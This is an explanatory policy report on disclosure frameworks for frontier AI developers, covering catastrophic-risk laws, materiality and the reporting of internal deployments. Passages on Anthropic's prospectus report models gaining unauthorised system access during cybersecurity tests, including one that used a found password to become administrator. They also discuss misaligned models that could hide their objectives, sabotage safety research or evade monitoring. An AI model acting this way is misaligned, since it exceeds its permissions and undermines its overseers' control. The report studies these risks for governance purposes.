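# Disclosure Frameworks for Frontier AI Developers: Catastrophic Risk and Supply-Chain Dependence

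## What a risk disclosure framework is and how the idea reached AI

A risk disclosure framework is a published set of topics, methods and formats by which a company reports its risks. Companies have had such frameworks for climate change since 2017 and for the loss of nature since 2023. They used them voluntarily at first, and some countries later required them to by law. Researchers, governments and industry bodies have since proposed similar frameworks for artificial intelligence. Some of these cover any company that uses AI, while others cover only frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

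The case for disclosure starts from the fact that frontier developers know more about their models and operations than outsiders do. A developer knows how it trained a model, which dangerous abilities turned up in testing, which safeguards failed, and how long it could keep running if a chip supplier or cloud company stopped serving it. Investors, governments and the public know what the developer publishes, and the developer decides what to publish, apart from what a few recent laws require. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast this with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and finance, where they see new products early. They write that AI regulators have often been caught off guard, and cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which left out foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which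 many AI products now rest). Public records of AI failures provide little of the missing information. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all about harm that deployed systems had already caused. It did not track near misses, known vulnerabilities or risks that developers anticipated.

Investors have their own version of the problem, and Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put it into two short formulas. An investor values a project at

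RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns (their standard deviation) and λ the investor's dislike of risk. Poor information then bends λ itself:

λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)

I is the size of the information gap between company and investor, λ₀ is the investor's attitude to risk when there is no gap, and s is how the investor reacts to the gap. Take a project with an expected return of 100 and a spread of 30, and an investor whose λ₀ is 1. With full information, the investor values it at 70. With a gap of 2, the value falls to about 18 if s is 0.5 and rises to about 89 if s is −0.5. Moreira Tomei and colleagues plot both values of s but estimate neither, so the model cannot be used to determine whether secrecy has made AI investors too timid or too bold. A more important limit here is that E(X) counts only the investor's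 own returns, while most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on other people.

When companies can choose what to disclose, they mostly report good news. For *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) gathered 7,856 AI-related filings made on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. Listed US companies use this form to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and their shareholders about significant events. A small language model classified the tone of the filings with enough text and rated 4,952 of them, about two thirds, as positive. Few filings mentioned safety. Tone is a crude measure, and many of these filings announce deals, which companies naturally describe in positive terms. The larger weakness is that the data exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies at the time and did not file Form 8-Ks.

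### How a voluntary framework can require anything

Most of these frameworks have no legal force, so they "require" disclosures only from companies that claim to follow them. The nature framework is voluntary, for example, but a company that announces a report in line with it has accepted a public list of items. The company must then cover each item or explain why it left the item out. Readers can check the report against the list, and without it few would notice that anything was missing. According to UN Sustainable Stock Exchanges' *Model Guidance on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2025), the nature recommendations are not a standard, yet 620 organisations had committed by July 2025 to report in line with them.

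Outside pressure can make such a commitment more binding. Some of it comes from investors. Moreira Tomei and colleagues count 1,395 investors, managing $59 trillion, who have endorsed the UN's principles for responsible investment and so undertaken to weigh non-financial disclosures. Stock exchanges can write a framework into their listing rules, which Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* describes as increasingly common for sustainability standards. Large customers can also ask their suppliers to disclose. China's climate disclosure standard is still voluntary, but according to Legal 500's *Climate Disclosure Implementation Framework Takes Shape* (2026), Chinese companies may start asking foreign suppliers for data before any rule takes effect. Governments can make disclosure a legal requirement. Under Target 15 of the Kunming-Montreal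 Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement on nature, they are supposed to make large companies and financial institutions disclose their biodiversity risks, dependencies and impacts.

Computer security offers an American precedent for moving from voluntary guidance to a binding rule. In 2011 the SEC issued nonbinding guidance on what companies should say about cyber risk in their annual reports. In 2023 it adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report material cyber incidents within four business days and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies adapted to the rule easily because the guidance had prepared them. If they are right, the voluntary period was useful, though twelve years is a very long time in AI.

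The move from a voluntary framework to law can also stall. Singapore and South Korea both delayed their climate reporting rules on the grounds that companies were not ready, according to Eco-Business' *Half of Asia-Pacific's top firms see nature as a business issue*. A voluntary framework gives a legislature something to adopt and gives companies practice in using it, but whether the legislature acts is a political decision.

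### From climate to nature

Most later frameworks copy the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set up in 2015. Its 2017 recommendations consist of 11 disclosures under four headings, usually called pillars:

- Governance: how the board oversees climate risk, and what management does about it.
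- Strategy: which climate risks and opportunities the company sees, how they affect its business and finances, and how its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios.
- Risk management: how the company identifies climate risks, how it manages them, and how this work fits into its general risk management.
- Metrics and targets: the measures the company uses, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets.

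Apart from the emissions figures, the information runs in one direction. The reader learns what a changing climate might cost the company.

The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) applied the same pillars to a broader subject. It grew out of a 2019 report in which the conservation group WWF and the insurer AXA urged the G7's environment ministers to set up a taskforce on the financial risks of biodiversity loss. The TNFD issued its recommendations in September 2023. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), they cover an organisation's dependencies on nature, its impacts on nature, the risks that follow from both, and the opportunities. For example, an almond grower depends on insects to pollinate its trees, but the pesticides it sprays kill some of those insects. This impact adds to the grower's risk of smaller harvests in later years.

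The list grew from 11 disclosures to 14. CGMA's *What are the TNFD recommendations?* counts three under governance and four under strategy. The other seven fall under risk and impact management (four) and metrics and targets (three). The new items concern the company's dealings with Indigenous peoples and local communities, the places where it operates, and the risks in its value chain, meaning its suppliers and customers as well as its own sites. The TNFD also published an assessment procedure, LEAP (locate, evaluate, assess, prepare), for companies that do not yet know what they depend on. According to IAS Plus' *TNFD recommendations on nature-related issues published* (2023), the recommendations are compatible both with standards written for investors and with those under which companies report their effects on everyone else.

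For AI, these additions make the TNFD a closer model than the TCFD. A frontier developer depends on other companies for chips, data centres and electricity, and its models could injure people who have never bought its products or its shares. Under a framework modelled on the TCFD, the developer would report a chip shortage as a business cost and injuries to outsiders as a legal risk. Under one modelled on the TNFD, it would report the dependency and the harm as subjects in their own right.

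In 2023 the TCFD's work passed to the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the IFRS Foundation, which writes reporting standards that governments can adopt into law. The ISSB has two standards so far, IFRS S1 on sustainability risks in general and IFRS S2 on climate. In November 2025 it said it would take up the TNFD's work as well. Accounting Today's *ISSB to take over work of TNFD on nature-related financial disclosures* reported that the ISSB planned at the time to have a draft of additional disclosure requirements ready by October 2026.

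In 2026 the ISSB chose a milder option. It will issue a Practice Statement, a guide to be read alongside its two standards "without changing the requirements" (IFRS Foundation, 2026). A company can ignore the guide and still comply with the standards. But the IFRS Foundation's *The proposed way forward for nature* adds that any jurisdiction may require its companies to use the guide, and that a full standard remains possible. The ISSB's chair, Emmanuel Faber, denies that this makes nature reporting optional. He argues, as quoted in ESG Today's *ISSB Decides to Develop Non-Mandatory Nature-Related Reporting Requirements*, that IFRS S1 already requires companies to report material information about nature, so the guide only tells them how. According to the IFRS Foundation, all 12 board members agreed in July 2026 that the draft was ready for a ballot and set a comment period of 120 days. Eco-Business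 has since reported that the proposal exists in draft.

BDO's *ISSB to advance nature-related disclosure standards using TNFD framework* reported that the TNFD planned to finish its technical work by the third quarter of 2026 and then pause. *TNFD växer*, a report in the Swedish trade publication Miljö & Utveckling, puts the latest total at 836 committed organisations in 57 countries and territories, 14 per cent more than in November 2025. More than 1,100 organisations already publish something in line with the recommendations, so some must be doing it without having signed up. The TNFD has also updated the recommendations and LEAP, and plans to turn LEAP into an ISO standard. Three years on, companies have a widely used voluntary list and the prospect of a guide that individual governments may or may not make compulsory.

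### The AI proposals

Proposals for AI risk disclosure have two origins. Safety researchers and governments wanted early warning of dangerous models, and drew on fields such as aviation and medicine, where people report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Specialists in company reporting drew on the annual report and frameworks like the TCFD's, because they wanted investors to understand how AI was affecting the companies they owned.

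Kolt and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal for safety disclosure. Developers would tell only governments about the design of their models, their current and upcoming training runs, and the uses they expect. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive safety test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and an account of the safeguards. A developer would see other developers' reports only if it contributed its own. The scheme could rest on voluntary commitments, with each developer paying a deposit that is returned in stages if it takes part in good faith. It could also rest on a law that shields developers from liability for what they report and punishes false reports. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer required to disclose its test results may decide to test less rigorously. Unlike TCFD disclosures, the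 reports would not go to investors or the public.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory publicly promised to define the severe risks it anticipated from its models and the circumstances in which it might decide not to deploy one. The resulting documents, called frontier safety frameworks, are the developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks.

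The first batch was uneven. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reported reactions at the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025. Lisa Soder, of the policy organisation Interface, objected to wording such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian developer Cohere, said her company's response dealt mainly with privacy, security, data and performance across languages, while other signatories had concentrated on more speculative long-term risks. Companies had answered different questions because each had set its own. The TCFD had solved this problem for climate disclosure by giving every company the same 11 items.

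The G7 countries came closer to that solution with the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened an online platform where developers report how they apply the code. They all answer the same questions publicly, so readers can compare their answers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed to file reports by mid-April. Hooker welcomed the common questions. Peter Sarlin, a co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, told the same audience that the growing number of voluntary schemes added to the burden on the people who build the systems.

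On the investors' side, Strauss and colleagues, who run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in New York, want the SEC to handle AI as it handled cyber risk, starting with a guidance note. The SEC would then add an AI item to Form 8-K, so that listed companies report serious AI incidents when they happen, and a standing section on AI to the annual report, Form 10-K. A company would report under the 8-K item when an incident has hurt its operations, customers, compliance or results, but never because of a model's abilities alone. They consider this a strength because investors and courts already understand this kind of test. Their plan would also undo changes made by the 2012 JOBS Act that let very large companies stay private and so outside the reporting system.

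In December 2025 the SEC's own Investor Advisory Committee asked for less, recommending that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", say whether the board oversees its deployment, and report, where material, how AI affects their internal operations and consumers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee's reasons were that 60 per cent of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, but only 40 per cent disclose anything about it and 15 per cent disclose anything about board oversight. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, answered that the agency should resist writing prescriptive disclosure rules for "every 'new thing' that affects a business", and the law firm thought the SEC was unlikely to act. The SEC has not yet issued guidance on AI disclosure, the step that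 preceded its rule on cyber risk.

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) follows the climate and nature frameworks most directly. The non-profit published it as a draft for testing in July 2026. It has ten disclosures under the same four pillars: two on governance, three on strategy, two on the management of impacts, risks and opportunities, and three on metrics and targets. Partnership on AI presents the draft as a way to use existing standards, none of which yet has a topic for AI. Like the TNFD, it covers both what might happen to the company and what the company might do to others.

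The table sets the six schemes against the three subjects that a full framework for frontier developers would need.

| Scheme | Main readers | Risks of deploying a model | Catastrophic scenarios | Supply-chain dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible reporting, from Kolt and colleagues | Governments; for risks and safeguards, also experts and participating developers | Uses, tests before and after release, incidents, near misses | Evidence of dangerous abilities and threat models, but no written scenario | Inventory of hardware, cloud providers and data-centre sites, for governments only |
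| Frontier safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments | The public | Circumstances in which the developer might not deploy | Severe risks, as each developer defines them | None in Hersey's account |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | The public | Common questions on risk and transparency | The code names chemical, biological and nuclear risks; no scenario item in Hersey's account | None in Hersey's account |
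| AI Disclosures Project plan, from Strauss and colleagues | Investors | Material incidents; yearly account of testing, monitoring and controls | No item | Outside model providers, data sources, reliance on a single cloud vendor |
| SEC Investor Advisory Committee, as Crowell & Moring summarise it | Investors | Material effects on operations and consumers | No item | No item |
| Partnership on AI draft | Investors and other stakeholders | Effects on people and society, incident reports, audit results | No item, though severity counts in ranking impacts | Supply chain, vendors and model providers |

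None of the six covers all three subjects properly. Kolt and colleagues come closest, with at least something on each. Their documentation list mentions "ecosystem dependencies (e.g., compute sponsors, API access)". But the hardware, cloud providers and data-centre sites appear in an appendix on cybersecurity, next to software components and known vulnerabilities, because a government would want to know where an attacker could get in. A developer could complete the list without saying how many companies could replace its main chip supplier, or how long it could operate without one. Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose that developers publish their quarterly spending on compute (processing capacity) for training, safety work and running models. This leaves a similar gap, because readers would learn how much compute a developer buys but not who sells it.

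The conclusion about the Seoul and Hiroshima schemes is less certain than the others, because it relies on a news report from early 2025 and the individual safety frameworks differ. But their stated purpose is to address dangers from models, so they are unlikely to include a chapter on suppliers.

The investors' proposals have the opposite gap, because none of the three tells a company to work out a catastrophic scenario and write it down. The nearest thing in climate reporting is the TCFD's request that a company describe how its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios. One of these must limit warming to 2°C or less, while a much hotter world is included only where it is relevant to the company. Securities law doesn't force the proposals to leave out catastrophic scenarios. Strauss and colleagues themselves point out that US courts weigh an event's probability against its magnitude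 when deciding whether it is material. Even a remote disaster could therefore qualify if it were large enough.

Even on supply chains, where these proposals are strongest, they are designed for companies that build on someone else's model. A bank or an airline that does so should tell investors about its "model provider dependencies", as Partnership on AI calls them, but a frontier developer is itself the model provider. It depends on the companies that make its chips, own its data centres and supply their power. Strauss and colleagues partly cover this. They mention reliance on a single cloud vendor, and they list a sudden loss of computing capacity among the warning signs that should make a company consider an 8-K filing. Partnership on AI mentions supply chains only in general terms and treats energy as an environmental issue. None of the six proposals would require a developer to disclose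 what would happen to it if its chip supply stopped.

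## Who has to report, and which risks count as material

What readers see in a risk report depends on a coverage rule, which determines which companies have to report, and a materiality test, which determines which of their risks are important enough to include. A voluntary framework can omit the coverage rule, but a law needs one, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each set one that targets frontier developers.

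### Which developers the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it applies from 1 January 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model they release.

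The compute threshold of 10^26 operations is high. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach it.

New York started with different thresholds from California's but ended up adopting the same ones. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which an earlier MultiState article put at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the act imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature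 would amend it. The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's two thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the new act as closely tracking the other two, and a version of the bill from before it was signed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same figures. Many of the act's main duties begin only in 2028, according to the National Law Review.

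The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Applies from | Whom it misses |
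|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | January 2026 | Developers of capable models that took less compute; for the full duties, developers with little revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | January 2027 | Same |
| Illinois act | Same | Same | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Same |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | August 2025 | Developers that keep their models off the EU market; developers below the line that the Commission has not designated |

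A compute threshold misses capable models that took little compute to train. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters to process each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that these companies' models may later pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

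The revenue threshold exempts well-funded laboratories with few customers from the heavier duties. A company that raised $10 billion and trained the most powerful model in the world would have only the lighter duties if it sold nothing. A fast-growing company whose revenue passes $500 million in February also has only the lighter duties until the following January.

Companies that adapt other developers' models mostly don't have to report either. The American laws set their thresholds by how much compute a developer has itself used, so a firm that downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards with a short training run probably falls far below them. All four laws also count only training compute, although a model can often solve harder problems when its operator lets it work longer on each answer.

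From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. Among other factors, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company falls under them. This is currently difficult because many developers don't publish their training compute. The legislature would have to act on the recommendation, whereas the European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold through secondary legislation.

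### The legal definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 confines its main duties to catastrophic risk, which it defines in several steps. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must come from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

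- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

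The list of causes narrows the definition more than the casualty figure does. Suppose a criminal group directs a model step by step through a cyberattack on a hospital network and 60 patients die. Because humans oversaw the attack, on the wording of the statute it does not qualify unless the model also escaped someone's control. If a model running a chemical plant makes a mistake that kills 100 people, that may not qualify either, since the same mistake by a human would probably be negligence, which is not on the list. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as a million small frauds.

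The EU's definition of systemic risk is looser. It has no casualty threshold and covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided they come from the most capable models and can spread widely. It includes the hospital case and probably the frauds, but it makes it much harder for a company to know in advance what it must assess.

### Material to whom

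California's definition uses the word "material", but the statute doesn't define it. In company reporting, the word has two main meanings. Under financial materiality, a company must report facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. Under impact materiality, it must report its significant effects on people, society or the environment, regardless of what those effects cost the company. Some rules, including the EU's sustainability reporting standards, require a company to report whatever passes either test, an approach known as double materiality.

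US securities law uses the investor test, and the leading case on uncertain events is *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then merged. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the Court adopted the test that Strauss and colleagues mention, which weighs the event's probability against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Under that wording, magnitude depends on what the event means for the company.

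An invented example shows the consequence. A developer is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that its model causes $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, because limited liability protects the rest of their property. Even if courts made the company pay for everything it could, the shareholders' expected loss would be

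0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year

which is 0.1 per cent of the company's value. In general, with probability p, harm H and company value V, society expects to lose p × H and shareholders expect to lose p × min(H, V). Once the harm exceeds the value of the company, the shareholders' figure stops rising.

| Harm, at a 0.1% yearly chance | Society's expected yearly loss | Shareholders' expected yearly loss |
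|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

To an investor who looks only at this company, the last three rows are the same risk, and it is small compared with the usual swings in a technology company's share price. The yearly figure understates the effect of a risk that never goes away. An investor who values a level stream of profits at a discount rate of 5 per cent would have to raise the rate to 5.1 per cent, which lowers the share price by about 2 per cent. But that adjustment is the same whether the harm is $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

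Human extinction is the most extreme risk, but it may have no bearing on which shares to buy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility, and so can one choosing between shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket chain.

One reply is that most large investors own a little of everything. In the $1 trillion catastrophe, a fund with 1 per cent of every listed company would lose $5 billion on the developer. If half of the remaining $500 billion of damage fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose another $2.5 billion. It therefore has good reason to care about harm that the developer will never pay for, and many of the investors who have endorsed the UN's principles for responsible investment are in the same position.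 But the other $250 billion falls on households and governments, outside the fund's investments, and deaths affect the fund only so far as they lower share prices. The reply also explains why some investors would ask about these risks without establishing that the company has a duty to answer. The test in *Basic* concerns the company's own activity, and it would be a stretch to read it as covering the fund's losses on other companies.

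The other reply, that magnitude alone can make a remote risk material, has better legal support. In *Basic* the Court drew on an earlier court's reasoning that a merger in which a small company disappears is like its death, so news of it becomes material sooner than news of lesser events. A catastrophe that bankrupts the developer is a death in the same sense. But the Court set no minimum probability, and the negotiations in *Basic* had already begun, so a lawyer could argue either way about a one-in-a-thousand risk. Even if the risk were material, the company would only have to disclose that it might be wiped out, because the investor test measures no harm beyond the company's own destruction.

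Impact materiality accounts better for the size of the harm. Under the EU's sustainability standards, a company judges a possible impact by how grave, widespread, hard to undo and likely it is. For human rights impacts, severity takes precedence over likelihood, so even a small chance of mass death would easily count as material.

Neither test supplies the probability, so the company would choose it. If the true figure in the example could be anywhere between 0.001 and 1 per cent, society's expected loss could be anywhere between $10 million and $10 billion a year.

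### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share prospectus shows what the investor test produces in practice. The company made it public on 26 October 2026 as a Form S-1, which companies file with the SEC before they first sell shares to the public. SEC rules require a section on the material factors that make the shares risky, but do not require probabilities. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

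A long list of risks proves little by itself. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. They have a legal reason to do so, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue later.

In the sentence that made the headlines, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised the concern that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports this concern without assessing it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, in which Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise such systems, if the systems are replicated, or if they operate with a high degree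 of autonomy.

Anthropic states more specifically that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have circumvented its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the company's warning that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could undermine its code and safety research or plant weaknesses in later models. The risk arises because Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of that code and do some of that research. The company adds that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives.

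The filing also discloses past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another incident from the filing, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets in September 2025 and broke into a few of them.

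None of these press accounts mentions the prospectus giving a probability of catastrophe, a scenario that runs from a cause to an estimated loss, or a measure investors could use to tell whether the danger was growing. Reporters may have missed something in 335 pages, but they would probably have noticed a figure for the chance of human extinction. The closest thing to a magnitude is Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning implies that the loss could be enormous but doesn't give an amount.

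Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put numbers on the risk elsewhere. Nolan cites his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying 25 per cent in September 2025, but for a wider set of outcomes that included the destabilisation of society and severe misuse. Neither figure applies directly to a prospectus, since he was talking about AI in general and set no date, but both are very large. Analysts expect Anthropic to be worth about $1.14 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times, and at that value a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $114 billion. If Amodei's estimate is sincere, it's hard to see why a reasonable investor wouldn't want to know it. The argument that the worst case affects all shares alike applies only to the extinction part of that estimate.

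Opinions of the filing differ mostly because people compare it with different things. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning", which is true compared with an ordinary prospectus. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, quoted by Mint, sees it as a sign that the American system works, because a company that wants the public's money has to set out the risks clearly. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He considers this a governance issue with consequences for society. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely for thezvi, is harsher. He finds that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

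On catastrophic risk the critics have the better case, although the defenders are right that few companies would volunteer this much. Anthropic repeatedly presents harm to other people as a risk to itself. It says a safety failure "could adversely affect our business" and that a serious incident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and stricter regulation. This is the correct approach under a test based on what matters to investors. An impact test would have required Anthropic to begin with who might be hurt, how many people that could be, and how likely it thinks that is.

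## Reporting the risks of deploying a model

Suppose a large frontier developer in California finishes training a model in January 2027. Its own engineers start using the model in February, and customers get access in June. In September, the model breaks into another organisation's computer system without being asked to. The developer's reporting duties change at each stage. It doesn't have to tell the public about the model until June, and it may not have to report the September break-in to anyone.

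### Before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a model as deployed only once the developer makes it available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger the public report required at release. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. These summaries are confidential, but a developer's published safety framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. Illinois has copied the three-month rule.

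Neither state specifies what a summary must contain. Because the duty covers "any assessment", the contents also depend on what the developer decided to assess. A one-page statement that the company looked for catastrophic risks and found them low would seem to comply, as long as the company was honest.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions that would fill this gap. The questions concern models that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also buy those models. If misaligned or compromised, such a model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety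 mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, the developer would explain how the internal model relates to the ones on sale and where it is much stronger. It would also report scores on public tests of AI research and programming, and the share of its internal computing used to run such models. Outsiders would then learn of a jump in ability months before release, and a rising share could be a sign that the company was automating its research. But competitors would learn the same things and might speed up their own work in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some of this after a short delay and giving sensitive figures only to regulators or trusted reviewers. They concede that the best-known tests may soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

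The usage questions cover the tasks a model does, how long it works without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers help outsiders judge how large an accident could become. A model that prepares training data for days on its own can do more damage than one that suggests a few lines of code to a programmer. By answering, a developer risks revealing how it works or alarming people. Charnock and colleagues think broad public summaries can protect trade secrets, but admit that no format stops a regulator from finding a practice worrying. That hardly harms anyone except the developer, since regulators are supposed to find worrying practices.

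Safety mitigations are the most dangerous thing to disclose, because an attacker, or a misaligned model, could use a detailed description of the monitoring to evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a developer can usually describe in public, from the safeguards that catch violations, which it should show only to trusted reviewers. Such reviewers can be very useful. In one case, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own staff had missed.

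Under governance, the developer would report which internal uses it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, which behaviours it watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them. Anthropic, for example, set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before it let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely. Readers could use such details to judge whether a few insiders had too much control over a powerful system. But a duty to disclose could discourage companies from scrutinising themselves, just as it could discourage testing. A company may also defend its own rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones.

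For developers that find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. Which safety mitigations are in place?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last question requires a number. A developer could answer the other three in terms too general to compare with last quarter's answers or another company's. The share of changes reviewed counts a glance the same as a day's careful reading, which is presumably why the question also covers the method.

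They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. By one test they cite, a change is significant if it invalidates the developer's safety case, its written argument that the model is safe enough to use. They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in the system card, the document that developers publish with a new model, because research that never leads to a release would otherwise go unreported. In the example, the developer would publicly describe its internal use by May, a month before customers see the model.

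### At release

In June the developer must publish a transparency report on its website, either before it releases the model or at the same time. Any frontier developer must give seven facts: its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its safety framework. It can put all this in the system card. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires the same items, but the four summaries must also be machine-readable.

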